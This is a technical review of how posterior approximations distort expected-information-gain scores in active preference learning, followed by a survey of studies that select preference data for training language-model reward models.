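| Posterior | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | EIG of sum query (nats) | EIG of difference query (nats) |
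|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.023 |
| Factorised variational fit | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Independent weights, correct variances | 2 | 2 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

The 19-fold difference in variance and the nearly tenfold difference in information gain both disappear, so a trivial detail now decides which query is chosen. If the difference query's features differ by 10% more, the program asks that query and gains 0.028 nats instead of 0.225. The last row shows that correct variances for the individual weights would not help, because the ranking depends on the correlation.

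Such posteriors arise in normal use. If each weight starts with a variance of 1.9, about 19 nearly even answers to the difference query produce this one. The factorised fit therefore gives a question the person has answered 19 times the same score as one the program has never asked.

Designers accept factorised fits because they are fast. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) uses one for this reason, treating the parameters as independent of the hidden states, and estimates information gain from samples drawn from the fit. The paper warns that this fit may be less accurate than a sampling method.

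### Other errors that affect some queries more than others

When the samples miss a peak of the posterior, the program passes over the most valuable query. In the earlier two-peaked example, a query that would tell the peaks apart scores zero if all the samples come from one peak. Any query on which the samples disagree even slightly scores higher, so the program will not choose the query that would reveal the other peak.

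Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model can share its mistakes. Each member's error in a reward difference then has a shared part and an individual part, and the ensemble's spread measures only the individual part. This can change which query is chosen if the proportion of the two parts varies between queries. For example, the total variance might be 1 for a query on an unfamiliar topic and 0.3 for one on a familiar topic, while the ensemble's spread captures only 0.1 and 0.25 of these. If the average predictions are 50-50, the ensemble's estimates of expected information gain are 0.012 nats for the unfamiliar topic and 0.029 for the familiar one, so the familiar one is chosen. Under the total variance, the expected information gain is 0.094 nats for the unfamiliar topic and 0.034 for the familiar one.

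If the program does not reweight or move the particles after an answer, they become stale, and the query just answered keeps its old score. If that query distinguishes two reward functions with 95% reliability, a second independent answer adds only 0.17 bits, but its score stays at 0.71 bits. The program would therefore repeat it instead of asking a new question worth 0.53 bits.

A wrong choice model can make noise look like information. Suppose the program assumes that a person identifies the right one of two equally likely reward functions with 95% reliability, but the comparison is confusing and the real figure is 60%. The program expects to gain 0.71 bits. In 40% of cases, however, it ends up 95% sure of the wrong function. The average change in the log probability of the right function is

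$$0.6\,\log_2\frac{0.95}{0.5} + 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.5} = -0.77 \text{ bits}.$$

If the program is wrong about how consistently people answer, an answer can make its beliefs worse on average, even if it computes the posterior exactly under its assumptions. An error that was the same for every query would affect all the estimates of information gain. But people are often less reliable on long or complicated comparisons, so the error differs between queries and also changes their ranking.

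### Whether later answers correct the error

The queries that a program chooses become its training data, so an error in their scores affects what the program learns next. Overestimated uncertainty usually corrects itself, though the answers that correct it may be wasted. Suppose the approximation gives one weight a variance of 1 when the next most uncertain weight has 0.5. The program asks about the first weight until its variance also reaches 0.5, which takes about four answers if the options differ by one unit and both answers are almost equally likely each time.

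Underestimated uncertainty lasts much longer because the program avoids the queries that would correct it. If every weight has a true variance of 1 but the approximation gives one of them 0.1, the program first reduces the variance of the others to 0.1. That takes about 36 answers per weight when both options in each query are almost equally likely to be chosen. A posterior peak that the approximation misses can stay hidden indefinitely. Answers to other queries may happen to contradict the peak it found, but a Markov chain that restarts from its last position may still fail to reach the missing one.

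Some errors persist even when the program asks the right question. In the correlated example, the factorised fit depends on the squares of the feature differences, which are the same for both queries, so it cannot reflect which one the person answered. Dropout has a related fault, because its spread need not shrink as the person answers more queries.

An overestimate of the person's reliability persists as long as the program keeps the same choice model. In the example with 60% reliability, two successive answers disagree 48% of the time. When they do, the program returns to 50-50 and again scores the same confusing query at 0.71 bits. Estimating the person's consistency from the answers can correct the overestimate, but only if the model allows consistency to vary as it actually does.

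*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found two of these patterns in active learning on a clustered dataset. Exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the network, which is a Gaussian process, selected points from every cluster. The factorised variational fit selected too many points from the outside of the data and none from many clusters, including all those closest to the centre. It did worse than random selection. Dropout also missed many clusters, because its uncertainty did not fall in clusters it had already sampled heavily. The Gaussian process's success suggests that the approximations, not the model, caused these failures. The factorised fit's problem was milder in deeper networks but did not disappear.

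Feedback also makes approximations harder to compare. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that success in active learning is not a reliable test of a neural network's posterior, because the selected data do not represent the whole pool and their effect on training depends on how the network overfits. Removing this selection bias can change which approximation appears best.

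### Evidence from controlled experiments

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) changed the posterior approximation in a location-finding test while keeping the score fixed. The program had to locate two objects by choosing where to measure their combined signal, and the posterior had several peaks. The distance between predicted and true measurements fell towards zero with MCMC but did not fall with a factorised variational fit, even though the assumed model was correct. The approximation affected both the choice of measurements and the final predictions, so the test does not show how much of the failure came from choosing worse measurements.

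Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, used dropout to sample networks that classified handwritten digits, then grouped the networks by the similarity of their predictions. Most of the samples fell around the peak of the approximate posterior, and few represented the more accurate models. Selecting by information gain then favoured queries that separated mediocre models from one another. They also constructed an example in which selection by information gain can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

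Their remedy ignores disagreements that hardly matter:

1. Draw pairs of networks from the approximate posterior.
2. Keep only pairs whose predictions differ on more than a set share of a reference pool.
3. Choose the query whose answer best separates the remaining pairs.
4. Lower the threshold as the model's error rate falls, so that later queries separate more similar networks.

For preferences, step 2 could discard pairs of reward functions that rank nearly all options the same way, but it cannot recover accurate models that the sampler missed.

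*Bayesian Batch Active Learning as Sparse Subset Approximation* (2019) reports that a variational last layer did better than dropout on the last layer in active learning on three image datasets. The paper suggests that selection by information gain is highly sensitive to the inference method. But changing the method changed the model's predictions as well as its queries, so better queries may not explain the whole difference.

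Even an exact posterior can give inaccurate scores early on. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) used simple models with exact updates to compare EIG with the "true" one-step gain, which averages over observations from the real data source rather than ones the model simulates. EIG's squared error, averaged over 50 random seeds, shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000. With few data, the model simulated future observations badly. EIG tracked the one-step gain better than it tracked the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty, which may explain why it can guide selection even though it measures that long-run fall poorly.

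*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "exact posteriors" to mean exact class probabilities for synthetic images, not posteriors over model parameters. A normalising flow generated the images, so its density gave the probability of each class. On 64-pixel ImageNet images, selecting those for which the classifier's probabilities were furthest from the exact ones reached the same intermediate accuracy with 47.8% fewer labels than selecting by predictive entropy. On an easier dataset with three animal classes, all the methods finished at about 97 to 98% accuracy.

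This score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact probabilities to the classifier's, so it requires the correct answer probabilities in advance. It can also detect confident mistakes that EIG misses. If all the posterior samples give "A" a probability of 95% when the correct probability is 5%, the divergence is 3.8 bits but the EIG is zero. The 47.8% therefore measures what perfect knowledge of the model's errors could save compared with entropy, not what a better posterior would save compared with EIG.

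None of the experiments above used preferences, and the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Khorasani and colleagues used classification tasks. The closest preference test is Merker and colleagues' work on faulty demonstrations, where editing the posterior improved the learned reward while the score stayed the same. This result supports the general mechanism, but it covers only one kind of error in scenes with eight features.

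### Scores that allow for a wrong choice model

Barlas and colleagues change both the update and the score. Their Gibbs posterior replaces the answer probability with the exponential of a loss:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\,\exp\big(-\omega\,\ell_\theta(Q, y)\big).$$

The learning rate $\omega$ controls how strongly an answer changes the posterior. The update weights the old distribution by $\exp(-\omega \cdot \text{loss})$, which equals the answer probability raised to the power $\omega$ if the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The Gibbs expected information gain averages the divergence between the new and old distributions over possible answers. Each answer's weight is the average of that exponential under the old distribution, rescaled so the weights sum to one.

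In the example with assumed 95% reliability, $\omega = 0.5$ raises the favoured function's probability to 81% instead of 95%. The predicted gain falls from 0.71 to 0.31 bits. If the person is really 60% reliable, the average loss falls from 0.77 to 0.15 bits. If they are 95% reliable, this protection reduces the program's average gain from 0.71 to 0.60 bits.

One of their tests, on preferences, used the basket comparisons described earlier, with ten queries per simulated person and a slider from 0 to 1. One condition subtracted a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5 from 40% of answers, subject to the slider's limits. In another, the noise was four or ten times larger than the model assumed. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs, with $\omega = 0.6$ for the Gibbs posterior.

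| Query selection and posterior | Correct model | Corrupted answers | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG, standard posterior | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Gibbs score, Gibbs posterior | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Random queries, Gibbs posterior | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| EIG, Gibbs posterior | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

The Gibbs method clearly reduced the error when answers were corrupted, but random queries with the same posterior did almost as well. The differences between these two rows are not convincing given standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the benefit seems to come from the cautious update. All the methods used a factorised variational posterior, which may have weakened the selection scores. The test queries were also random, which may have favoured random training queries.

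The complete procedure took 8,047 seconds for ten corrupted answers with the Gibbs score, 7,388 with standard EIG and 4,826 with random queries. The Gibbs score took about 9% longer than standard EIG, and random selection took 40% less time than the Gibbs score. In location finding, where the researchers used MCMC, 30 measurements took almost 15 hours with the Gibbs score and a power likelihood, and about 12 with the standard method.

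Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, start from a worst case. An imaginary opponent may change the joint distribution of parameters and answers, within a limit on its average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the assumed model. The experimenter chooses the design with the best guaranteed gain. For a fixed strength of protection, the score is Sibson's $\alpha$-mutual information. For a query with listable answers, it is

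$$I_\alpha(Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y\Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[P(y \mid Q,\theta)^\alpha\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score becomes ordinary EIG, and smaller values of $\alpha$ give more protection against errors in the posterior. The matching posterior raises each answer probability to the power $\alpha$. Near $\alpha = 1$, the score is approximately EIG minus $(1-\alpha)/2$ times the variance of the information gained, so it penalises queries whose value depends on a rare, very informative answer.

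Suppose that, on one query, 1% of the posterior predicts "B" with certainty and the rest predicts "A" with certainty, for an EIG of 0.081 bits. On a second query, half the posterior gives "A" probability 0.655 and half gives it 0.345, for an EIG of 0.070 bits. The maximin scores with $\alpha = 0.5$ are 0.029 and 0.036 bits, so the second query now ranks higher. With $\omega = 0.5$, the Gibbs score of the first query stays at 0.081 bits, because raising zero or one to a power doesn't change it, while the second query scores 0.018 bits. The two robust scores can therefore select different queries even when they use the same posterior update.

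Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the maximin score on linear regression with unexpectedly heavy-tailed noise and on an A/B test with more variable responses than the model assumed. At the best value of $\alpha$ for each problem, the error with optimised designs fell from 0.257 to 0.247 in regression and from 0.106 to 0.071 in the A/B test, over 10,000 simulated experiments. Standard posteriors were overconfident, and lowering $\alpha$ improved coverage.

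On the A/B test, the lowest average error was 0.071 for the maximin score and 0.076 for the Gibbs score. At the setting that gave 0.071, the maximin design put all 100 participants in one group, which may minimise the average error under the chosen priors but collects no evidence about the other group. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing how wrong the model is.

For two-way comparisons, the maximin score uses the same answer probabilities as the sample estimator, so it adds little computation. When the possible answers cannot be listed, computing the score requires nested Monte Carlo, and optimising the noisy estimates can select poor designs. In a ten-dimensional regression problem with 256 outer and 16 inner samples, designs chosen by directly optimising the estimates fell short of the best score by 0.282 on average. A randomised policy that stayed close to a uniform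 starting distribution reduced the shortfall to 0.018.

### Checks to run before trusting the scores

Simulated users are the most direct check because the designer knows their reward functions. The program draws a true reward from the prior, simulates answers, and runs the complete selection loop. On a small version of the problem, a long MCMC run can serve as the reference. The designer should repeat the test with answers that violate the choice model, such as random clicks or less consistent answers to complicated queries.

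Coverage checks should include reward differences as well as individual weights. In the correlated example, a 95% interval from the factorised fit contains the true sum only 46% of the time but the true difference 99% of the time. If the approximation has the correct variance for each weight but ignores the correlation, every single-weight interval has 95% coverage, while the interval for the sum has 84%.

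The same simulations can compare predicted with realised information gain. If $\theta^*$ is the simulated person's true reward, the realised gain from answer $y$ is

$$\log_2 P(y \mid Q,\theta^*) - \log_2 P(y \mid Q,D).$$

The realised information gain from a single answer can be negative, but the average should match the predicted EIG if the posterior and choice model are right. The designer should compare the average with the prediction separately for each kind of query. In the correlated example, the factorised fit predicts 0.042 nats for both queries, but the realised averages are 0.225 and 0.023 nats. A realised gain far below the prediction can also be a sign of unexpected answer noise, as when a predicted gain of 0.71 bits becomes a loss of 0.77 bits.

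With real people, $\theta^*$ is unknown, but the program can test the assumed noise by repeating questions. Two independent answers agree 90.5% of the time if each is 95% reliable, but only 52% if each is 60% reliable. The program should space out the repetitions, because people who remember their first answer will appear too consistent.

Another check is to score the same pool of queries with two different approximations. Their complete rankings can correlate well and still disagree at the top, so it is better to take the first approximation's top query and compare its score under the second with the second's best score. In the correlated example, the factorised fit might choose a query that has only 10% of the best score under a full covariance matrix. Agreement is reassuring only if the approximations have different weaknesses. Two ensembles built on the same pretrained model, for example,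 may agree because they share an error.

Calibration should be checked on answers to randomly chosen queries, since selected queries do not represent the pool. Suppose the true reward lies in a peak that the approximate posterior misses, and one random query in ten separates that peak from the visible one. About two of 20 random queries will then separate them. If the program predicts each of those two answers with 95% confidence, both predictions should fail only once in 400 cases, but usually both will fail. Good calibration alone is not enough, because it tests only the average prediction.

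Finally, a control that selects queries at random should use the same posterior method, number of answers and training procedure as the method being tested. Without this control, a designer could credit the query score for an improvement that came from better inference, as the basket experiment illustrates. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each method needs about 50 runs to reduce the standard error of the difference in mean accuracy to 1 point.

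## Measured gains in preference data for language models

Gleave and Irving calculated that 100,000 preference comparisons for a language model, at five minutes each, would take one person over four years of full-time work. Their attempt to save labels by active selection did no better than random selection. Later studies report savings in labels ranging from none to tenfold, but most choose queries by a score other than EIG, few use answers from people, and their baselines differ.

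### Learning a reward from recorded human answers

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same Reddit summaries as Gleave and Irving. They approximated the posterior with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Their program selected comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and saw the recorded human choice for each one only after selecting it. The baseline selected comparisons at random from the same pool.

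Plain EIG did no better than this baseline on the Reddit data, even when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues blame redundancy within batches. The pool has only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven comparisons for each, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by EIG were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, therefore adds a bonus for variety:

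$$\text{score}(Q) = \widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(Q) + \lambda\,\hat H(\text{prompts chosen so far, plus the prompt of } Q).$$

The entropy $\hat H$ measures how widely the chosen prompts spread over the language model's feature space, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. The program builds each batch as follows:

1. Represent every prompt by the language model's features, and find how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset.
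2. Count how many of the prompts chosen so far fall within that distance.
3. Give a larger bonus to prompts in sparse regions and a smaller one where the program has already chosen neighbours.
4. Add the best-scoring comparison to the batch, update the counts and repeat. The EIG estimates stay fixed until the next round of training.

This avoids computing the joint information gain of the batch. With the bonus, almost every batch contained only distinct prompts. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit preferences equally well, averaged over five runs. On news summaries, which the reward model had not trained on, it needed 68% fewer. At five minutes per comparison, a 33% reduction from 10,000 labels would save about 275 hours of work. BAL-PM also outperformed three rules that add randomness to EIG, and it performed worse when either the EIG term or the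 bonus was removed.

Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's negative result. They labelled only one of 16 random comparisons at each step, which makes near-duplicates less likely. It also limits how much a good score can help, since the best of the 16 may not be much better than the average one.

The bonus depends on the quality of the language model's features. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could get large bonuses if they are scattered across the feature space. Melo and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences and did not train a language model with it.

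### Information about rewards and information about the best responses

A reward model that guides a language model has to be most accurate about the best responses. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested whether informative queries help achieve this. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and the program chose two of them to compare. Ten small network heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features approximated the posterior. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences simulated the answers. The baseline compared two random responses.

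The information-seeking rule, infomax, picks the pair whose answer probability varies most across the heads. Unlike EIG, this score does not adjust for the answer noise $p(1-p)$, so the two rank queries alike only when the noise is similar across queries. In the simulator, two answers to the same query agreed 62% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across queries. The probability of agreement is $1 - 2p(1-p)$, so the noise averaged 0.19 out of a possible 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Infomax should therefore rank most queries much as EIG would, although it can undervalue a query with a clear favourite by about half compared with a near tie.

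To test the learned reward model, the program used it to pick the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 prompts. The simulator then calculated the probability of preferring this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Averaged over five runs, infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which selects the highest-scoring response under each of two randomly drawn heads. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random queries with about a tenth as many.

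Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax selects queries about responses already known to be poor. Suppose the rewards of two leading responses are independent, with the same mean and a variance of 0.5 each, while two other responses have means eight units lower and variances of 2. The EIG is 0.094 nats for comparing the leaders and 0.231 nats for comparing the poor responses. Both infomax and EIG would therefore select the poor pair, although neither response has a realistic chance of being the best.

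The study also tested how well the ensemble predicted pairs of answers jointly, which is a more thorough check than a calibration test. The ensemble did much better than a single network at this, although the two predicted individual answers about equally well. Joint predictions depend on whether the heads disagree in the right places, because one answer should change the prediction of another.

### Choosing queries while the language model trains

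Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed. In online training, the program updates the model as answers arrive, so later queries compare its newest responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model this way in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, the program generated 16 responses and used the same infomax score, asking about the pair whose answer probability varied most across 100 reward heads. A reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, simulated the answers.

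They compared four algorithms:

- **Offline:** collect all the answers on responses from the starting model, fit a reward model, then train the language model.
- **Periodic:** do the same, but switch to responses from the latest model after every 25,600 answers.
- **Online:** update the reward model and the language model after every 64 answers, comparing two random responses out of the 16.
- **Information-directed:** update online in the same way, but choose the pair with the ensemble.

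With fewer than 20,000 answers, the information-directed algorithm matched the offline algorithm with 200,000. This tenfold reduction combines the effects of online updating and better queries. The difference between the last two algorithms is the fair test of query selection. Asghari and colleagues plot this difference but do not report it as a reduction in the number of answers needed. They conclude that online updating and query selection each help greatly. Part of the online gain also depends on adding a small positive number to every training signal, a change unrelated to queries. This prevented the collapse that earlier online methods suffered after a certain amount of training.

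The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at one million answers, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $1 - \tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$ to each algorithm's win rate after $n$ answers, with $a$ and $b$ as free parameters. The projection extends the offline curve from 200,000 answers to a billion. With these curves, the saving grows as a power of $n$ that depends on the ratio of the two values of $b$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 answers and a thousandfold one at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. The projected saving is very sensitive to the fit, since a ratio of 1.8 would reduce it to about 230-fold.

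Infomax may have worked better here than in the earlier study because the language model kept improving. As the model stops writing poor responses, the program can no longer waste queries on them. The program also had ten times as many heads, which may have helped by reducing sampling noise. By the formula given earlier, a score has a relative standard deviation of about 47% with ten independent posterior samples and 14% with 100. But noise cannot fully explain the earlier result, because double Thompson sampling did well with the same ten heads.

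Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection in online training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the language model's responses are most varied, measured by entropy, and then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. A response's implicit reward measures how much more probable the response has become since training began.

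This rule does not approximate a reward posterior, and it is a poor substitute for EIG. A prompt can have many possible responses even when the model predicts accurately which ones people prefer. A large difference in implicit reward between two responses usually means that the model already predicts which one people will prefer, so the label may add little information. The study therefore tests one popular kind of active selection, but not selection by information gain.

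In tests on four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs of responses from the same model, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. Three reward models of different quality and OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels. The extra time is hard to justify when another model supplies labels cheaply, but it would matter less if each label took a person five minutes.

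Active selection helped most when training was unstable. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness data and a safety-trained reward model as judge, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection (standard deviation 15.9 between runs) but barely changed under active selection. The difference came from a few random-selection runs that collapsed, and it was much smaller with the two stronger models tested in the same way.

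### Deciding which prompts need a label

A program can also save labels by not asking about some prompts at all. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, used an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts to send to the labeller and to label the others itself. For each batch of prompts, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 20 responses to each prompt, and let every network in the ensemble vote for its favourite.
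2. Compute the entropy of the votes, and split the batch into prompts with high and low disagreement.
3. For a high-disagreement prompt, let one randomly drawn network choose the first response. Choose as the second the response whose reward difference from the first varies most across the ensemble, and ask for a label.
4. For a low-disagreement prompt, take the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and use that prediction as the label.
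5. Train the language model on both kinds of label, but train the ensemble only on the ones it did not produce itself.

Vote entropy would equal EIG if the program could ask which of the 20 responses is best and each network predicted its own favourite with certainty, because the second term of the EIG formula would then be zero. The actual question compares only two responses, and its answer may be noisy. Two equally good responses can split the votes even though comparing them would reveal almost nothing. To avoid such pairs, the program excludes any comparison whose answer entropy, averaged over the networks, exceeds 0.6 nats. The EIG formula subtracts this average instead of applying a cutoff.

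A deterministic reward model supplied the labels. The main baselines were online DPO, which compares two ordinary responses from the current language model, and SEA, an earlier method that also chooses pairs with an ensemble and uses some synthetic labels. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate model judges the responses, corrected for that model's preference for long ones. The number of labels used is in brackets.

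| Language model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer labels than SEA and did at least as well. Its lead was clear only for the Qwen model, and the Llama-3-8B results come from a single run. Singhal and colleagues also tested whether the choice of prompts mattered, or only the smaller number of labels, by sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random. With random selection, Llama-3.2-1B learned less from the same number of labels in all three paired runs. This would happen one time in eight if the two methods were equally good, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. In *CoAct* (2026), similarly, an outside labeller answers selected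 comparisons and the program labels others itself.

### Collecting a dataset for later training

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used active selection to build datasets that other developers could reuse. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, and a selection rule determined which pair to label. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model approximated the posterior, and a large language model judged the responses. Melikidze and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on each dataset with DPO, and a separate reward model on the same data.

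Their uncertainty-maximising rule, InfoMax, shares a name with the variance rule above but uses a different score. It gives each response a reward interval around the ensemble mean, and picks the pair with the widest range of plausible answer probabilities. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two mean rewards, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations across the ensemble, and $\kappa$ sets the width of the intervals, the score is

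$$\sigma\big(\Delta + \kappa(s_1+s_2)\big) - \sigma\big(\Delta - \kappa(s_1+s_2)\big).$$

This formula ignores the correlation between the two rewards. Suppose the heads disagree about the overall level of both rewards but agree exactly on the difference between them. The EIG is then zero, but with $\Delta = 0$, $\kappa = 1$ and both standard deviations equal to 1, the score is 0.76. A pair with independent rewards and standard deviations of 0.5 has a lower score, 0.46, although its EIG is higher, at about 0.05 nats.

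The table gives the improvement over the starting model. The downstream score is an average across tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general response quality. RewardBench 2 tests the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 on the downstream score and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as insignificant.

| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
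|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB, which seeks strong responses | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Best of four random responses against another of them | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best response against worst | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen 3 model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
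| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

InfoMax was clearly worse than random pairs for training the language model and 0.019 better for the reward model, just below the threshold. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality, and they beat random selection on both measures. DRTS draws two reward functions from the ensemble and takes the best response under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response beats the other, so both uncertainty and a large expected difference make a pair more likely to be chosen.

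With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results from the original UltraFeedback dataset. The savings are only in labels, since generating responses from 30 models for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the experiments also had the judge score every response in advance.

Melikidze and colleagues argue that large quality differences give DPO a less noisy signal. Under the logistic choice model with $\beta = 1$, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 10 percentage points when the responses differ by 0.2 units of reward, but by 90 points when they differ by 3 units. If the three-unit difference were already known exactly, the query's EIG would be zero. DPO can still learn from the pair, because it uses the two responses as examples of what to write and what to avoid.

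With two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules, but random pairs did much better than they had with DPO, provided the dataset was large. The pairs from two fixed Qwen models, which had given the best DPO result, did much worse. A dataset's usefulness therefore depends on the training method as well as on the queries.

### Why the results conflict

The studies used different scores to select queries. Only Melo and colleagues used the EIG itself, and it beat random selection on the Reddit data only after they added a bonus for variety. The variance rule in the two Google studies closely approximates the EIG, InfoMax in *ActiveUltraFeedback* approximates it more loosely, and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested does not approximate it. The choice of score cannot fully explain the differences in results, because the same variance rule fell behind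 in one Google study and was part of the best algorithm in the other.

These savings are relative to different baselines. BAL-PM's 33% saving is relative to random choices from the same pool, so it comes from query selection alone. The tenfold saving at Google DeepMind is relative to offline training, so it includes any gain from online updating. If online updating alone had reduced the number of labels fivefold, for example, better queries would have contributed only a further factor of two. AERO's saving is relative to another active method, and some of it comes from using more synthetic labels.

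The second stage of Oh and colleagues' rule favors large differences in estimated reward, similar to DRTS and DeltaUCB, but only DRTS and DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection. One likely reason is that responses from thirty models of different sizes vary widely in quality, while responses from a single model tend to be similar. Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair is informative when the candidates come from the current language model. Asghari and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, since their candidates also came from the current model and selection still helped.

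The results also depend on how the labels are used. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' test, where the reward model picked the best of 100 responses from one model. It did worse than random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the chosen pairs became the training data. Comparing two strong responses helps a reward model rank them, but it gives DPO no clear example of a bad response.

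Asghari and colleagues avoided this conflict by training the language model on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, as well as on the labelled pairs. These additional responses included some to prompts that had no labels. The queries could therefore be chosen to improve the reward model. This distinction does not explain all the results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, because DeltaUCB also beat InfoMax by 0.042 on the reward benchmark.

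Melo et al. cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% between human annotators on preference data for language models. If both annotators have the same probability of choosing the more popular response, that probability is between 72% and 85%. With that much noise on every comparison, one label conveys at most 0.15 to 0.40 bits, however well the program chooses the query. The reward model that labelled AERO's data had no such noise, so each label could convey up to 1 bit. Asghari et al. and Dwaracherla et al. included random noise in their simulated answers, but it followed the logistic model that their reward models assumed, and people's answers may not.

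Both Google studies also used the same simulator to answer queries and to judge the final responses, so a language model that exploited the simulator's mistakes would appear to improve. Oh and colleagues observed this kind of failure with their weakest reward model, which preferred the trained model's responses over 90% of the time in some runs while accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points. The last-layer methods of Shen and colleagues and of Cercola and colleagues also needed fewer labels, but those studies used reward models to answer queries too.

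None of these language model studies asked people the selected queries during training. Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun all replayed human answers from existing datasets. These answers contain real human noise, but the program can choose only from pairs that someone has already labelled. Gleave and Irving note that this may understate the benefit, because newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the pool. Live queries could also do worse than replayed ones if the program tends to select comparisons that people find confusing.

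With live annotators, a program could also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score each combination of comparison and annotator, because annotators differ in reliability and expertise. A medical comparison, for example, might be much more informative when a doctor answers it than when a layperson does. Scoring these combinations by EIG requires a model of each annotator's reliability, which the program would have to learn from the same limited supply of answers.
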